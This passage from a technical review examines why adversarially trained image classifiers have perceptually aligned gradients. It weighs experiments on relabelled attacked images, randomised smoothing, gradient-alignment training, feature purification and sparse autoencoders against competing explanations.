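| Use random noise instead of attacks | Recognisable gradients | Recognisable gradients | Recognisable gradients | Noisy gradients, if training needs attacked images as negative samples |
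| Train with a very small budget | Gradients still partly noisy | Gradients still partly noisy | Recognisable gradients at little cost in accuracy | Gradients still partly noisy |
| Train for recognisable gradients without attacks | More robust | More robust | More robust | More robust |

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to classify photographs from adversarial changes alone. They built their training sets in four steps:

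1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each true class to one particular other class.
3. Change the image until the network assigns it to the target class, keeping the change within a small budget (an ℓ2 length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10).
4. Store the changed image with the target class as its label.

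A photograph of a dog may then have the label "cat" although it still looks like a dog. The researchers trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine merged classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

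Guessing would be right about a tenth of the time. With random targets, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, so the network has to learn from the faint changes. The attack might add a little visible content of the target class, but Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Goh that this leakage accounts for only a little of the accuracy.

The fixed rule is a harder test. If every dog has the label "cat", a network can fit the training set perfectly by recognising dogs and answering "cat". This strategy would get almost every test image wrong. The network's 43.7% accuracy therefore shows that it learned a good deal from the faint changes, even though the visible content also predicted the training labels.

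The same data gave evidence on why attacks made for one network also fool others. The team used a ResNet-50 to make a fixed-rule set and trained networks of five different designs on it. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by attacks made for the ResNet-50. Both results would follow if those designs tend to pick up the same faint patterns as the ResNet-50.

### The same test on medical images

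In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets on five medical tasks. The images included tissue slides, X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The attacks stayed within an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that a common class can't dominate the result.

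Networks trained on the relabelled images did better than chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The pneumonia task has only two classes, so a target that differs from the true class must be the other class. In that case the visible content consistently indicates the wrong answer, as it does under the fixed rule of Ilyas and colleagues.

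Networks trained on the original images did best on ordinary test images. Adversarially trained networks came second, scoring about 2 to 12 percentage points lower. On tissue slides they scored 76.08% against 88.55%. When the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, adversarially trained networks did better than those trained on the original images on four of the five tasks, scoring 45.78% against 24.89% on tissue slides. Networks trained only on the relabelled images mostly fell to just above chance.

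The faint patterns thus help on images from the same source but don't survive mild damage to the image. Mouton and colleagues don't determine whether the patterns come from anatomy or from how laboratories prepared and recorded the images, and they suggest testing independently collected data next. They also show one CT slice on which the robust network's gradient concentrates on the region around the kidney, while the ordinary network's looks almost like noise. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that perceptual alignment isn't limited to photographs of everyday objects.

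### What the relabelled images leave open

These results show that adversarial changes contain information about the real classes, but they don't confirm the assumption in the selection view that this information consists of separate faint patterns. The sparse data of *Feature Purification* would give the same results, although none of its patterns is faint.

For example, suppose again that there are 10,000 patterns, with 30 present in each input, and ignore the noise. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of the dense mixture. An unaltered input typically has a component of about 0.01 along u, and its sign matches the label. An attack of length 0.11 towards the other class changes this component to about 0.10 with the opposite sign, which matches the new label. A network trained on the relabelled inputs can therefore fit them by checking the sign along u, and the same rule classifies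 unaltered inputs correctly. Yet the attack is too small to have erased any of the patterns present, since each has a size of at least 0.18.

Goh's example combines a useful pattern with a useless one. The reply by Ilyas and colleagues to that example doesn't apply here, because the dense mixture is itself useful.

Gorton and Lewis offer another interpretation, based on superposition. They propose that attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", which a new network can learn from. The toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues give an example. In their network B, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 adds real evidence for class 2 but also changes the evidence for class 3 because of overlap. A network trained on many such attacks could learn from the real evidence for the target class, even though it comes with interference.

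Gorton and Lewis state this reading in a table of phenomena that superposition might explain, but did not test it. One could test it by running the relabelling experiment on toy networks with different amounts of overlap. If overlap makes ordinary attacks look meaningless, attacks on a network without it should consist only of evidence for the two classes involved, and training on those attacks should still work. The relabelling result alone therefore can't distinguish selection from either version of the cleaner-features view.

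### Attacks that fool only one network

Some adversarial changes contain nothing that another network can learn. Nakkiran produced them by making an attack fool one network while other networks kept giving the right answer. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of a network f for the target class. His attack lowers a sum of two terms:

loss of f for the target class + average loss of ten other networks for the true class

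All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The second term penalises changes that also move the ten networks' predictions towards the target, so the changes that remain are mostly specific to f.

Nakkiran first checked whether the attacks fooled a freshly trained network that had played no part in making them. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class on the list. The last two columns show how often a network trained on those images gave the correct class of an unaltered test image, and how often it gave the next class:

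| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Trained network gives the correct class | Trained network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks almost always fooled f but rarely fooled the new network. A network trained on the attacked images learned to recognise dogs but label them as the next class, evidently because the changes contained nothing better to learn. The second term may also have strengthened faint patterns of the true class, so the changes may contain some useful patterns. Any such patterns would point to the picture's true class rather than the attacker's target.

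He also built a task in which the data contain no vulnerable direction. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (1) with a little random noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. When a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, wrong labels included, changes of only 0.01 were enough to alter its predictions on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data but lost its robustness with further training. Fitting the wrong labels requires the output to change sharply between nearly identical images, and an attacker can exploit these sharp changes.

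Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had not claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because fixing a network's defects would then still leave some adversarial examples. They also took the result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from attacks that don't transfer. When they added his attacks to their comparison of five designs, the new point fell on the same trend.

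Their reply to another of his suspicions is less well supported. Nakkiran suggested that an ordinary attack might add useful patterns by accident, as when turning a dog into a plane makes the picture slightly bluer. Ilyas and colleagues answered that if the changes contained only a little useful pattern, a network trained with the fixed rule would rely mainly on the visible content and predict the next class. Their own networks predicted the correct class more often. In Nakkiran's replication, this also held for ordinary ℓ2 attacks (33.2% correct class, 27.3% next class), but with ℓ∞ attacks the network predicted the next class more often (40.4%, against 23.7% for the correct class). His ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the original one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but which class is predicted more often clearly depends on the attack.

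### Where the visible noise comes from

An ordinary network's vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data and partly from the network. Nakkiran describes the gradient as the sum of a part along the image manifold, which contains features, and a random part that points off the manifold. This fits Melamed and colleagues' finding that off-manifold weights can stay near their random starting values, which differ between networks. But ordinary attacks fooled a new network 52% to 83% of the time. Random weights can't explain this, so the attacks must also exploit something the networks share.

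None of these experiments examined how the gradients look. The best clue is the earlier finding, from *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, that averaging the adversarial changes from several networks reveals recognisable shapes. Averaging cancels only content that varies from network to network. It would therefore preserve the apparent noise if that noise consisted of useful patterns that all the networks had learned, or of a dense mixture set by the data and the labels.

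This suggests that much of the visible noise is specific to individual networks, although the shared patterns may cause much of the transferable vulnerability. If so, selection would explain why robust networks lose accuracy and resist attacks made for other networks, but a different process would do more to make the gradients clearer. That process might involve off-manifold weights or arbitrary arrangements of overlapping features. The inference is tentative because people may notice the shapes in an averaged picture and overlook the faint shared patterns beside them.

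### Recognisable gradients without adversarial training

If gradients become recognisable only when a network trains on attacked images, the cause might be the attack procedure and not the robustness it produces. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over random noise. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The average changes slowly as the image changes, which gives a mathematical guarantee. If the smoothed classifier assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ to its two most likely classes, its answer stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 length below

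(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise but no adversarial attacks. To change an image into a chosen class, they took 300 steps that raised the average logit of that class over 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images had visible features of the class, as with adversarially trained networks, but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a generated solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. Noise with σ = 1 tended to give one coherent object, while σ = 0.25 gave scattered parts.

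This result counts against the version of the implicit-model view in which attacked images serve as negative samples. Training with random noise doesn't search for images to which the network wrongly gives a low energy, so negative samples can't be necessary for recognisable gradients. The result is easy to reconcile with the other views. For a linear classifier with weights w, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the score by 0.5‖w‖₂, as much as the worst ℓ2 attack of length 0.5. Noise and attacks both penalise sensitivity in every direction, which is all the off-manifold argument requires.

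Two secondary comparisons, both judged by eye, also bear on the explanations. In the first, a network trained with both noise and attacks, which earlier work had shown to have much stronger robustness guarantees, produced images about as good as those from noise alone. Added robustness therefore doesn't always bring clearer pictures. In the second, raising the logit of a class gave better images than lowering the classification loss. This would be expected if logits contain some information about how typical an image is, because the loss discards that information. But this is only weak evidence, since the comparison used different step sizes and a biased estimate of the loss gradient.

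### Recognisable gradients at very small budgets

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, approached the question from the other side and asked how little robustness is enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent:

| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
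|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients followed the pictured object at every budget. Attacks of 32/255 on these networks turned a cat into something like a dog and a frog into something like a deer, while attacks on the ordinary network only made the images noisy.

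Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as alignment in networks without high robustness. That is accurate for an attack of 8/255, but under an attack of 4/255 the network trained at 1/255 is much more robust than an ordinary one, with 34.33% accuracy compared with 0.01%. The result shows that training at 1/255 is enough to produce alignment without measurably reducing accuracy on unaltered images, but it doesn't separate alignment from robustness.

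The early appearance is hard to reconcile with a simple form of the selection view. An attack of 4/255 lowers this network's accuracy from 90.95% to 34.33%, so the network still depends heavily on patterns that the attack can erase or reverse. Yet its gradients look like image content, so a pattern can be fragile at 4/255 and still be recognisable. The selection view could still hold if the unrecognisable patterns are the very faintest ones, which a budget of 1/255 already removes, but it did not predict where the threshold would lie.

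The off-manifold account predicts this order of events, with clearer gradients first and a loss of accuracy only later. A measurement on photographs of birds fits this too. Aggarwal and colleagues used networks trained only on species labels to draw a box around each bird, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with one drawn by a person:

| Training budget | Species correct | Bird located |
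|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 60.37% |
| 0.5 | 78.69% | 77.93% |
| 1 | 75.88% | 74.55% |
| 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% |

Location was best at the smallest budget and worsened as the budget grew, much like the rise and fall that Srinivas and colleagues found in the similarity between gradients and the score. The measurement doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a gradient, but it measures perceptual alignment only indirectly, because it concerns where the network finds evidence and not what the evidence looks like.

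### Training for recognisable gradients directly

Noise and small budgets both change robustness and observe the gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, did the opposite. They trained on unaltered images only and added a term for the direction of the gradient:

total loss = classification loss + λ · sum over classes c of (1 − cosine similarity between the gradient of class c's output and a target direction for c)

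The cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The target direction for class c should show how to make the image look more like a member of c, and the researchers tried four sources for it:

- **One image.** The direction from the current image to one arbitrary training image of class c.
- **Class mean.** The direction to the average of all training images of class c.
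- **Nearest neighbour.** The direction to the most similar image in a small sample from class c.
- **Diffusion model.** The score for images of class c minus the score for images in general. This difference is the ideal classifier's gradient, described earlier.

They also considered copying the gradients of an adversarially trained network, but rejected this as a test because the copying could itself transfer that network's robustness.

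The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks:

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
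| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four targets led to images with recognisable features of the chosen class and made the networks much more robust. Robustness also improved in networks of other designs and on other datasets. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target gave 65.96% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, compared with 46.04% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust.

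A small two-dimensional example shows how this might work. All the data lie on one straight line, in six clusters that alternate between two classes. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 units apart, so a point has to move about 22 units along the line before it is closer to the other class. Ordinary training gave perfect accuracy, but an attack of length 15 reduced it to zero by moving points off the line. With the nearest-neighbour target, which points along the line, accuracy under the same attack was 75.5%.

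### Smaller or smoother gradients as the cause

Penalising large gradients makes a network more robust, whatever the gradients look like. Ganz and colleagues respond that their added term does not depend on gradient size. They compared their networks with ordinarily trained ones that used the same settings. They also varied λ and tried several targets and network designs. But they report no measurements of gradient size and did not train a network towards equally regular but meaningless targets.

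The argument about size is incomplete because a change of direction can also shorten the gradient. In the earlier three-coordinate example, changing the gradient from (1, 0, 5) to (1, 0, 0) cuts its length from 5.1 to 1, and the classifier still fits the labels. On the manifold view, losing the useless off-manifold part makes the network robust, so a shorter gradient is consistent with that view. Testing this would require measuring the gradient's length relative to the gap between class scores, because multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 lengthens the gradient without changing robustness.

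Smoothness is a more serious alternative. Suppose a network matched the one-image target exactly, with a gradient of a(r_c − x) for class c, where r_c is the chosen image and a is a constant. Its score for the class would then be

score of c = −(a/2) · ‖x − r_c‖² + a constant

The difference between any two class scores would be a linear function of the image, with the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker would find no sharp local changes to exploit. The same calculation holds if each r_c is a fixed pattern of static. Comparing photographs with one arbitrary example per class is a poor way to classify them, so the real network, which reached 79.46% accuracy, did not follow the formula closely. Still, the added term pushes the network toward the formula whether or not its targets look meaningful.

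One image and the class mean gave similar results (46.63% and 47.25%), which fits this concern because it suggests that the quality of the target doesn't matter much. The better result for the diffusion target suggests that it does matter, but the researchers used the best λ they found for each method, which was 1.5 for the diffusion target and 0.2 for the other three. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the ℓ2 results were 61.02% for the diffusion target with λ = 3 and 15.47% for one image with λ = 0.1.

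Ganz and colleagues took the diffusion target at a medium noise level because it looked meaningless at very low noise. But the ideal classifier for noisy images already resists small changes, much like the smoothed networks of Kaur and colleagues. Copying its gradient may therefore pass on robustness, which Ganz and colleagues were trying to avoid when they rejected robust teachers.

A simple control would rearrange the pixels of every target image in the same random way, which would make the targets look like static but preserve their lengths and their distances from one another. If networks trained with these targets were about as robust, regularity would explain the gain. If they were much less robust, the visible content of the targets would matter. Until someone runs such a control, the experiment shows that training gradients towards meaningful directions makes networks robust, but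 it doesn't show that the robustness comes from the meaning of those directions.

### Which explanations can be true together

The relabelled datasets show that adversarial changes are not always meaningless defects, and Nakkiran shows that they do not always consist of patterns useful to other networks. Smoothing with random noise rules out any explanation that requires a search for attacks during training. The results at small budgets count against the idea that all fragile features are unrecognisable. Training for aligned gradients rules out very little, because every family of explanations predicts the outcome.

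Selection and reduced overlap are easy to combine, as in Elimadi's proposal that dropping weak features leaves more room for the rest. Selection and off-manifold robustness can also operate together, because they act on different parts of the gradient. Selection acts on useful faint patterns, which occur in real photographs and so lie along the manifold, while off-manifold robustness acts on the random part, which leads away from it. It is still unclear how much of the gradient each part makes up.

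Purification is one way a network can become robust to off-manifold changes. In the sparse data of Allen-Zhu and Li, an input with 30 active patterns out of 10,000 can vary realistically only in the amounts of those 30. The dense mixture spreads its squared length almost evenly over all 10,000 patterns, so only about 0.3% of it lies in the realistic directions. Removing the mixture therefore removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from the data. The two views still differ about independently trained networks, which should share a dense mixture but not the leftovers of their random starting weights.

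## Testing the synthetic models' predictions on image networks

The synthetic models make predictions about quantities that researchers can calculate only when they know the true features, such as how much of an unrelated pattern a neuron contains. In an image network, they have to measure a substitute, and the result supports the theory only to the extent that the substitute tracks the original quantity. Substitutes used so far include the angle between two sets of weights and an attack's side effects on unrelated classes.

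### Neurons before and after adversarial training

*Feature Purification* predicts that adversarial training leaves each neuron's main direction in place and removes only a weak mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and with ResNets of 16 and 34 layers. They measured the similarity of two weight vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign, and made three predictions for most neurons, with rough thresholds:

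- Trained weights have little in common with the random starting weights (a cosine below about 0.2).
- Weights after adversarial training closely resemble the same neuron's weights after ordinary training (above about 0.8).
- Different neurons in a network have different weights (below about 0.2).

They examined ResNet-34 one layer at a time, so that changes in lower layers could not confuse the comparison:

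1. Train the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images.
2. Freeze every layer below the chosen one, and reset the chosen layer and all those above it to random weights.
3. Train the reset layers in the ordinary way for 50 epochs and record the chosen layer's weights.
4. Train the same layers adversarially and record the weights again.

After the third step, the network correctly classified more than 80% of unaltered images but no attacked ones, even though its lower layers came from a robust network. After the fourth, it correctly classified more than 65% of unaltered images and more than 42% of attacked ones. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the neurons behaved as predicted in both early and deep layers.

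This is the most direct image test of any of the synthetic models. A cosine of 0.8 is very unlikely to arise by chance, since two random vectors with 363 entries (the number of weights in a first-layer AlexNet neuron) typically have a cosine of about 0.05. The result counts against the idea that robust training has to replace a network's features with new ones. But a cosine of 0.8 still allows a substantial change, equivalent to an angle of 37° or to removing a perpendicular part three-quarters as long as the part that remains. The mixture formula gives a higher cosine, about 0.96, with 10,000 patterns and 30 of them active.

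The schedule also favoured small changes. Allen-Zhu and Li ended the fourth step as soon as accuracy matched that of the first, because neurons can drift or even swap roles if training continues. The experiment shows that a small change is enough to make a layer robust, but it can't show whether adversarial training from random weights leads to the same features as ordinary training, since no neuron in one network then has a known counterpart in the other.

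Allen-Zhu and Li also made pictures of individual neurons. The weights of a first-layer AlexNet neuron form a colour patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which they displayed directly. For deeper neurons, they started from a random image and took 2,000 gradient steps to excite the neuron, with only a mild pull towards plain grey. The images from robust networks were much easier to recognise. The picture for one neuron in a deep layer showed a car mixed with other patterns before adversarial training and a cleaner car afterwards. Stronger attacks during training produced a stronger effect. Engstrom and colleagues had already found such a contrast between separate networks, and these pictures show that it can also develop within a single neuron.

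Finally, Allen-Zhu and Li tested the prediction that attacks on robust networks involve fewer patterns than attacks on ordinary ones. They used the Lasso, a method that approximates an image with as few features as possible, to rebuild adversarial changes from a robust network's features. As predicted, changes that fooled robust networks needed fewer features than changes that fooled ordinary ones.

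However, the comparison favours this outcome. Pixels affect these networks only through the first layer, so an input gradient is a weighted sum of that network's first-layer filters. An attack on the robust network is therefore made of the same features that Allen-Zhu and Li used to rebuild both networks' attacks, while an attack on the ordinary network is made of different ones. They checked that the robust features could rebuild the ordinary network's attacks almost exactly, but not that they were equally suited to rebuilding both networks' attacks from only a few features. Features learned from photographs without any classifier would give a fairer comparison.

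### Learning curves on constructed images

Li and Li predict that ordinary training learns weak but plentiful patterns and that adversarial training learns strong but rare ones. In their synthetic data, they could erase one kind of feature and see whether the network still classified correctly from the other. Nobody can do this cleanly with a photograph, so they used the inversion procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to construct images that matched the originals' representations in a trained network. They counted images constructed from an ordinarily trained network as examples of non-robust features, and those from an adversarially trained network as examples of robust features. They then trained new networks on the original images, using one method or the other, and tracked how many of each kind of constructed image the networks classified correctly during training. They used a ResNet18 with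 an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits, and a much larger ResNet with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

On all three datasets, ordinary training mainly raised accuracy on the non-robust images. Adversarial training limited this accuracy and raised accuracy on the robust images.

Almost any theory would predict this result. The robust images were built so that an adversarially trained network represents them the same way as the originals, so another adversarially trained network should classify them well. Engstrom and colleagues found that a small change to an image is enough to make an ordinary network represent it like a different image, and adversarial training makes networks ignore small changes. The curves mostly confirm that networks trained by the same method represent images similarly.

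They also don't test the theorem's assumption that weak patterns are numerous enough to outgrow strong ones. A direct test would be to remove fine texture from photographs in stages and check whether ordinary training switches to learning the robust features at some point.

### Sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks

The overlap between features is even harder to measure, because it requires a list of the features. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features out of many:

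activations ≈ sum over features of (strength × direction), with few non-zero strengths

They argue that activations are harder to rewrite in this form when a layer has more superposition, so a larger error indicates more superposition.

Gorton and Lewis tested ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues had released in 2020. They trained autoencoders on the output of each network's four main stages, with eight times as many features as the stage has dimensions. One version allowed exactly 8, 16 or 32 features to be active at a time. They also rescaled each network's activations to the same average and spread, so differences in overall size can't explain differences in error. At every limit on active features, the autoencoders had lower error on the more robust networks.

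Gorton and Lewis conclude that robust training reduces superposition in real networks, and write that they have no other hypothesis for why the autoencoder's error is lower. The error could also fall because robust networks keep less information. Suppose an ordinary network describes each image with 40 equally strong features and a robust network uses 20, with all features perpendicular in both. An autoencoder limited to 32 features has to leave out 8 of the ordinary network's features, or 20% of the variation, but none of the robust network's. The error falls from 20% to zero, although no features overlap in either network.

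Robust networks probably discard some information, since they are less accurate on unaltered images. In a crowded layer, discarding features would also reduce overlap among the remaining ones, so both interpretations could be right. In a layer with spare room, only the loss of information would apply. The discarded information is unlikely to be mostly visible content, because Engstrom and colleagues could reconstruct a picture from a robust network's representation of it.

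As a control, training an autoencoder on random activations with the same variances and correlations as each network's real activations could distinguish the two interpretations. If the error still fell as robustness rose, the error would depend on how few directions the activations occupy, not on how the features are arranged.

The width of the layers is also uncertain. Gorton and Lewis report 2,048 dimensions for the last stage, but Stevinson and colleagues report 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. This may be only a mistake in the description, but the difference matters because the number of dimensions determines how crowded a layer is.

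Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active, since an attack that exploits interference should activate many at once. They compared a one-step attack with projected gradient descent, using 100,000 images for each condition:

| Average number of active features | Unaltered images | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
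| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

On 15 September 2025, they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between unaltered and attacked images in their chart of these results. The corrected chart shows a 2.8-fold rise in the last stage, which agrees with the table.

They interpret the jump from 126 to 351 as a sign that repeated attack steps exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer. This explanation fits the one-step attack less well, because that attack left the last stage almost unchanged. If it also fooled the network on most images, as one-step attacks often do with ordinary networks, a successful attack does not need the extra features. The extra features may appear because projected gradient descent continues after the network's answer has changed.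 The later steps could push the activations far from the autoencoder's training data, and unfamiliar activations may take more features to describe. Testing harmless image changes that move the last stage equally far would show whether the increase in features is specific to attacks.

An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also miss an attack entirely. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They replaced the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then ran the rest of the network. The attacks had originally fooled the network on every image. They still fooled it on 98% to 99% of images when the replacement was in layer 2, 5 or 8, and on 89% when it was in layer 11. The autoencoder's features therefore carry most of what makes an attack work.

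### Overlap between class directions

Researchers can read feature directions from the weights only in a classifier's last layer, because each class score there has its own weight vector. Stevinson and colleagues used this to test their account of attacks on image networks. They trained vision transformers from scratch with a layer of m units inserted just before the k class scores. When m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap.

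For each successful attack δ from a class s to a class t, they calculated two numbers for every other class c:

predicted side effect on c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

actual side effect on c = (input gradient of c's score) · δ

The predicted effect depends only on the last layer's weights, while the actual effect depends on the whole network. The comparison leaves out classes s and t because the attack's purpose already determines what happens to their scores. The table shows how closely the predicted and actual effects agreed across the remaining classes, and also lists accuracies from a separate comparison in the appendix. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

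| Units per class (m/k) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of side effects, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of side effects, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average overlap of class directions, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 images correct | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images correct | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
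| Attacked images correct | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

In one example, an attack that changed a network's classification from truck to car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as the class directions predicted. The correlation fell in the same way in other designs, from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in an MLP-Mixer, another network that processes images in patches. The ResNet-50 classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly even with two units, so poor accuracy does not explain the high correlations in narrow layers.

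Part of the fall in correlation comes from geometry alone. For small changes, the actual side effect on class c equals w_c·u, where u is the change that the attack causes in the narrow layer. The predicted side effect is the same product with w_t − w_s in place of u, so the correlation depends on how closely these two vectors align. In two dimensions, they can't point in very different directions if both raise the target's score relative to the source's. If ten class directions were evenly spaced around a circle and u were random apart from meeting this condition, the correlation across all ten classes would average 0.64. The measured 0.89 is well above this, so attacks do follow the predicted direction. But in a wider layer, u can differ more from w_t − w_s, which would lower the correlation even if interference mattered just as much.

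Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without a narrow layer. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may make networks vulnerable to attack. However, the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how many succeed. Melamed and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights makes networks more robust to changes that move inputs out of the data subspace, so weight decay may have two opposing effects. Measuring accuracy under attack at each weight-decay setting would show which effect is larger.

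### Successful attacks without overlap in the last layer

The synthetic task and the image networks differ most clearly when there are as many units as classes. At that width, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded in the synthetic task, but attacks on the vision transformer reduced its accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%.

The small remaining overlap of 0.12 is unlikely to be the cause. Ten directions spread as far apart as possible overlap by 1/9, or 0.11. In that arrangement, a step from one class towards another leaves all the other scores unchanged.

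Stevinson and colleagues use the low accuracies to argue that vulnerability is not just a weakness of small networks. As the layer narrowed, accuracy fell on both degraded and unaltered images, while accuracy under attack was low at every width. The argument is reasonable, but the same figures count against overlap in the last layer as the main cause. Overlap fell by four-fifths as the layer widened, yet accuracy under attack barely changed. Accuracy under attack was 20% of accuracy without an attack in the narrowest network and 15% in the widest, whereas the overlap account predicts that this percentage should rise with width. Weaker attacks might reveal an effect of overlap that a budget of 2/255 hides.

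Attacks fail in the synthetic task partly because the network uses the same evidence that defines the correct class. In a vision transformer, no such definition links the pixels to the last layer. Twelve layers of computation lie between them, and a change to the pixels that nobody would recognize as a cat can still move the last layer's activations in the "cat" direction.

Several causes could be at work in those twelve layers. Features without labels may overlap there, as Stevinson and colleagues expect, since the layers have only 384 dimensions. The network may contain dense mixtures, or off-manifold weights left over from its random start. It may also respond to faint patterns that do predict the class. In Allen-Zhu and Li's layer-by-layer experiment, ordinary training of the upper layers alone left the network with no robustness, which suggests that a fault could lie at almost any depth.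 Widening every layer of the transformer would test the overlap account more strongly than widening only the last.

The arrangement of classes also depends on how well the network performs. Among transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, different random starts led to similar arrangements, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues then started from a transformer pre-trained on about 14 million images, which reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about evenly spaced, and their order varied from run to run. The researchers infer that the shared arrangement reflects which classes a network tends to confuse. In their synthetic task, attacks rarely transferred between networks with different arrangements. If the same holds for images, attacks should transfer less between highly accurate networks, provided the networks were pre-trained separately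 and share no weights.

### What the synthetic data leave out

The experiments on overlap also do not test perceptual alignment. Stevinson and colleagues point out that alignment is a property of the input gradients of adversarially trained networks, while their account is about activations. Elimadi tested only the small autoencoder and lists as an open question whether less superposition makes real networks easier to interpret.

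In the synthetic models, features are vectors that the researcher defines in advance. Photographs come with no such list, and a patch of fur could count as one feature or as hundreds. Each image test therefore used a different stand-in for a feature, such as a neuron, a trained network's representation, an autoencoder feature or a class direction. Agreement between these tests would be weaker evidence than it seems, because they measure different things.

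The models also lack spatial structure. Li and Li's network adds up its responses to all patches, so shuffling the patches of an input doesn't change its output. It would give the same output if a dog's ears were moved below its paws. Their model could at most explain why recognisable parts appear in an image, such as the overlapping solar dishes that Kaur and colleagues obtained, but not why the parts form a coherent animal.

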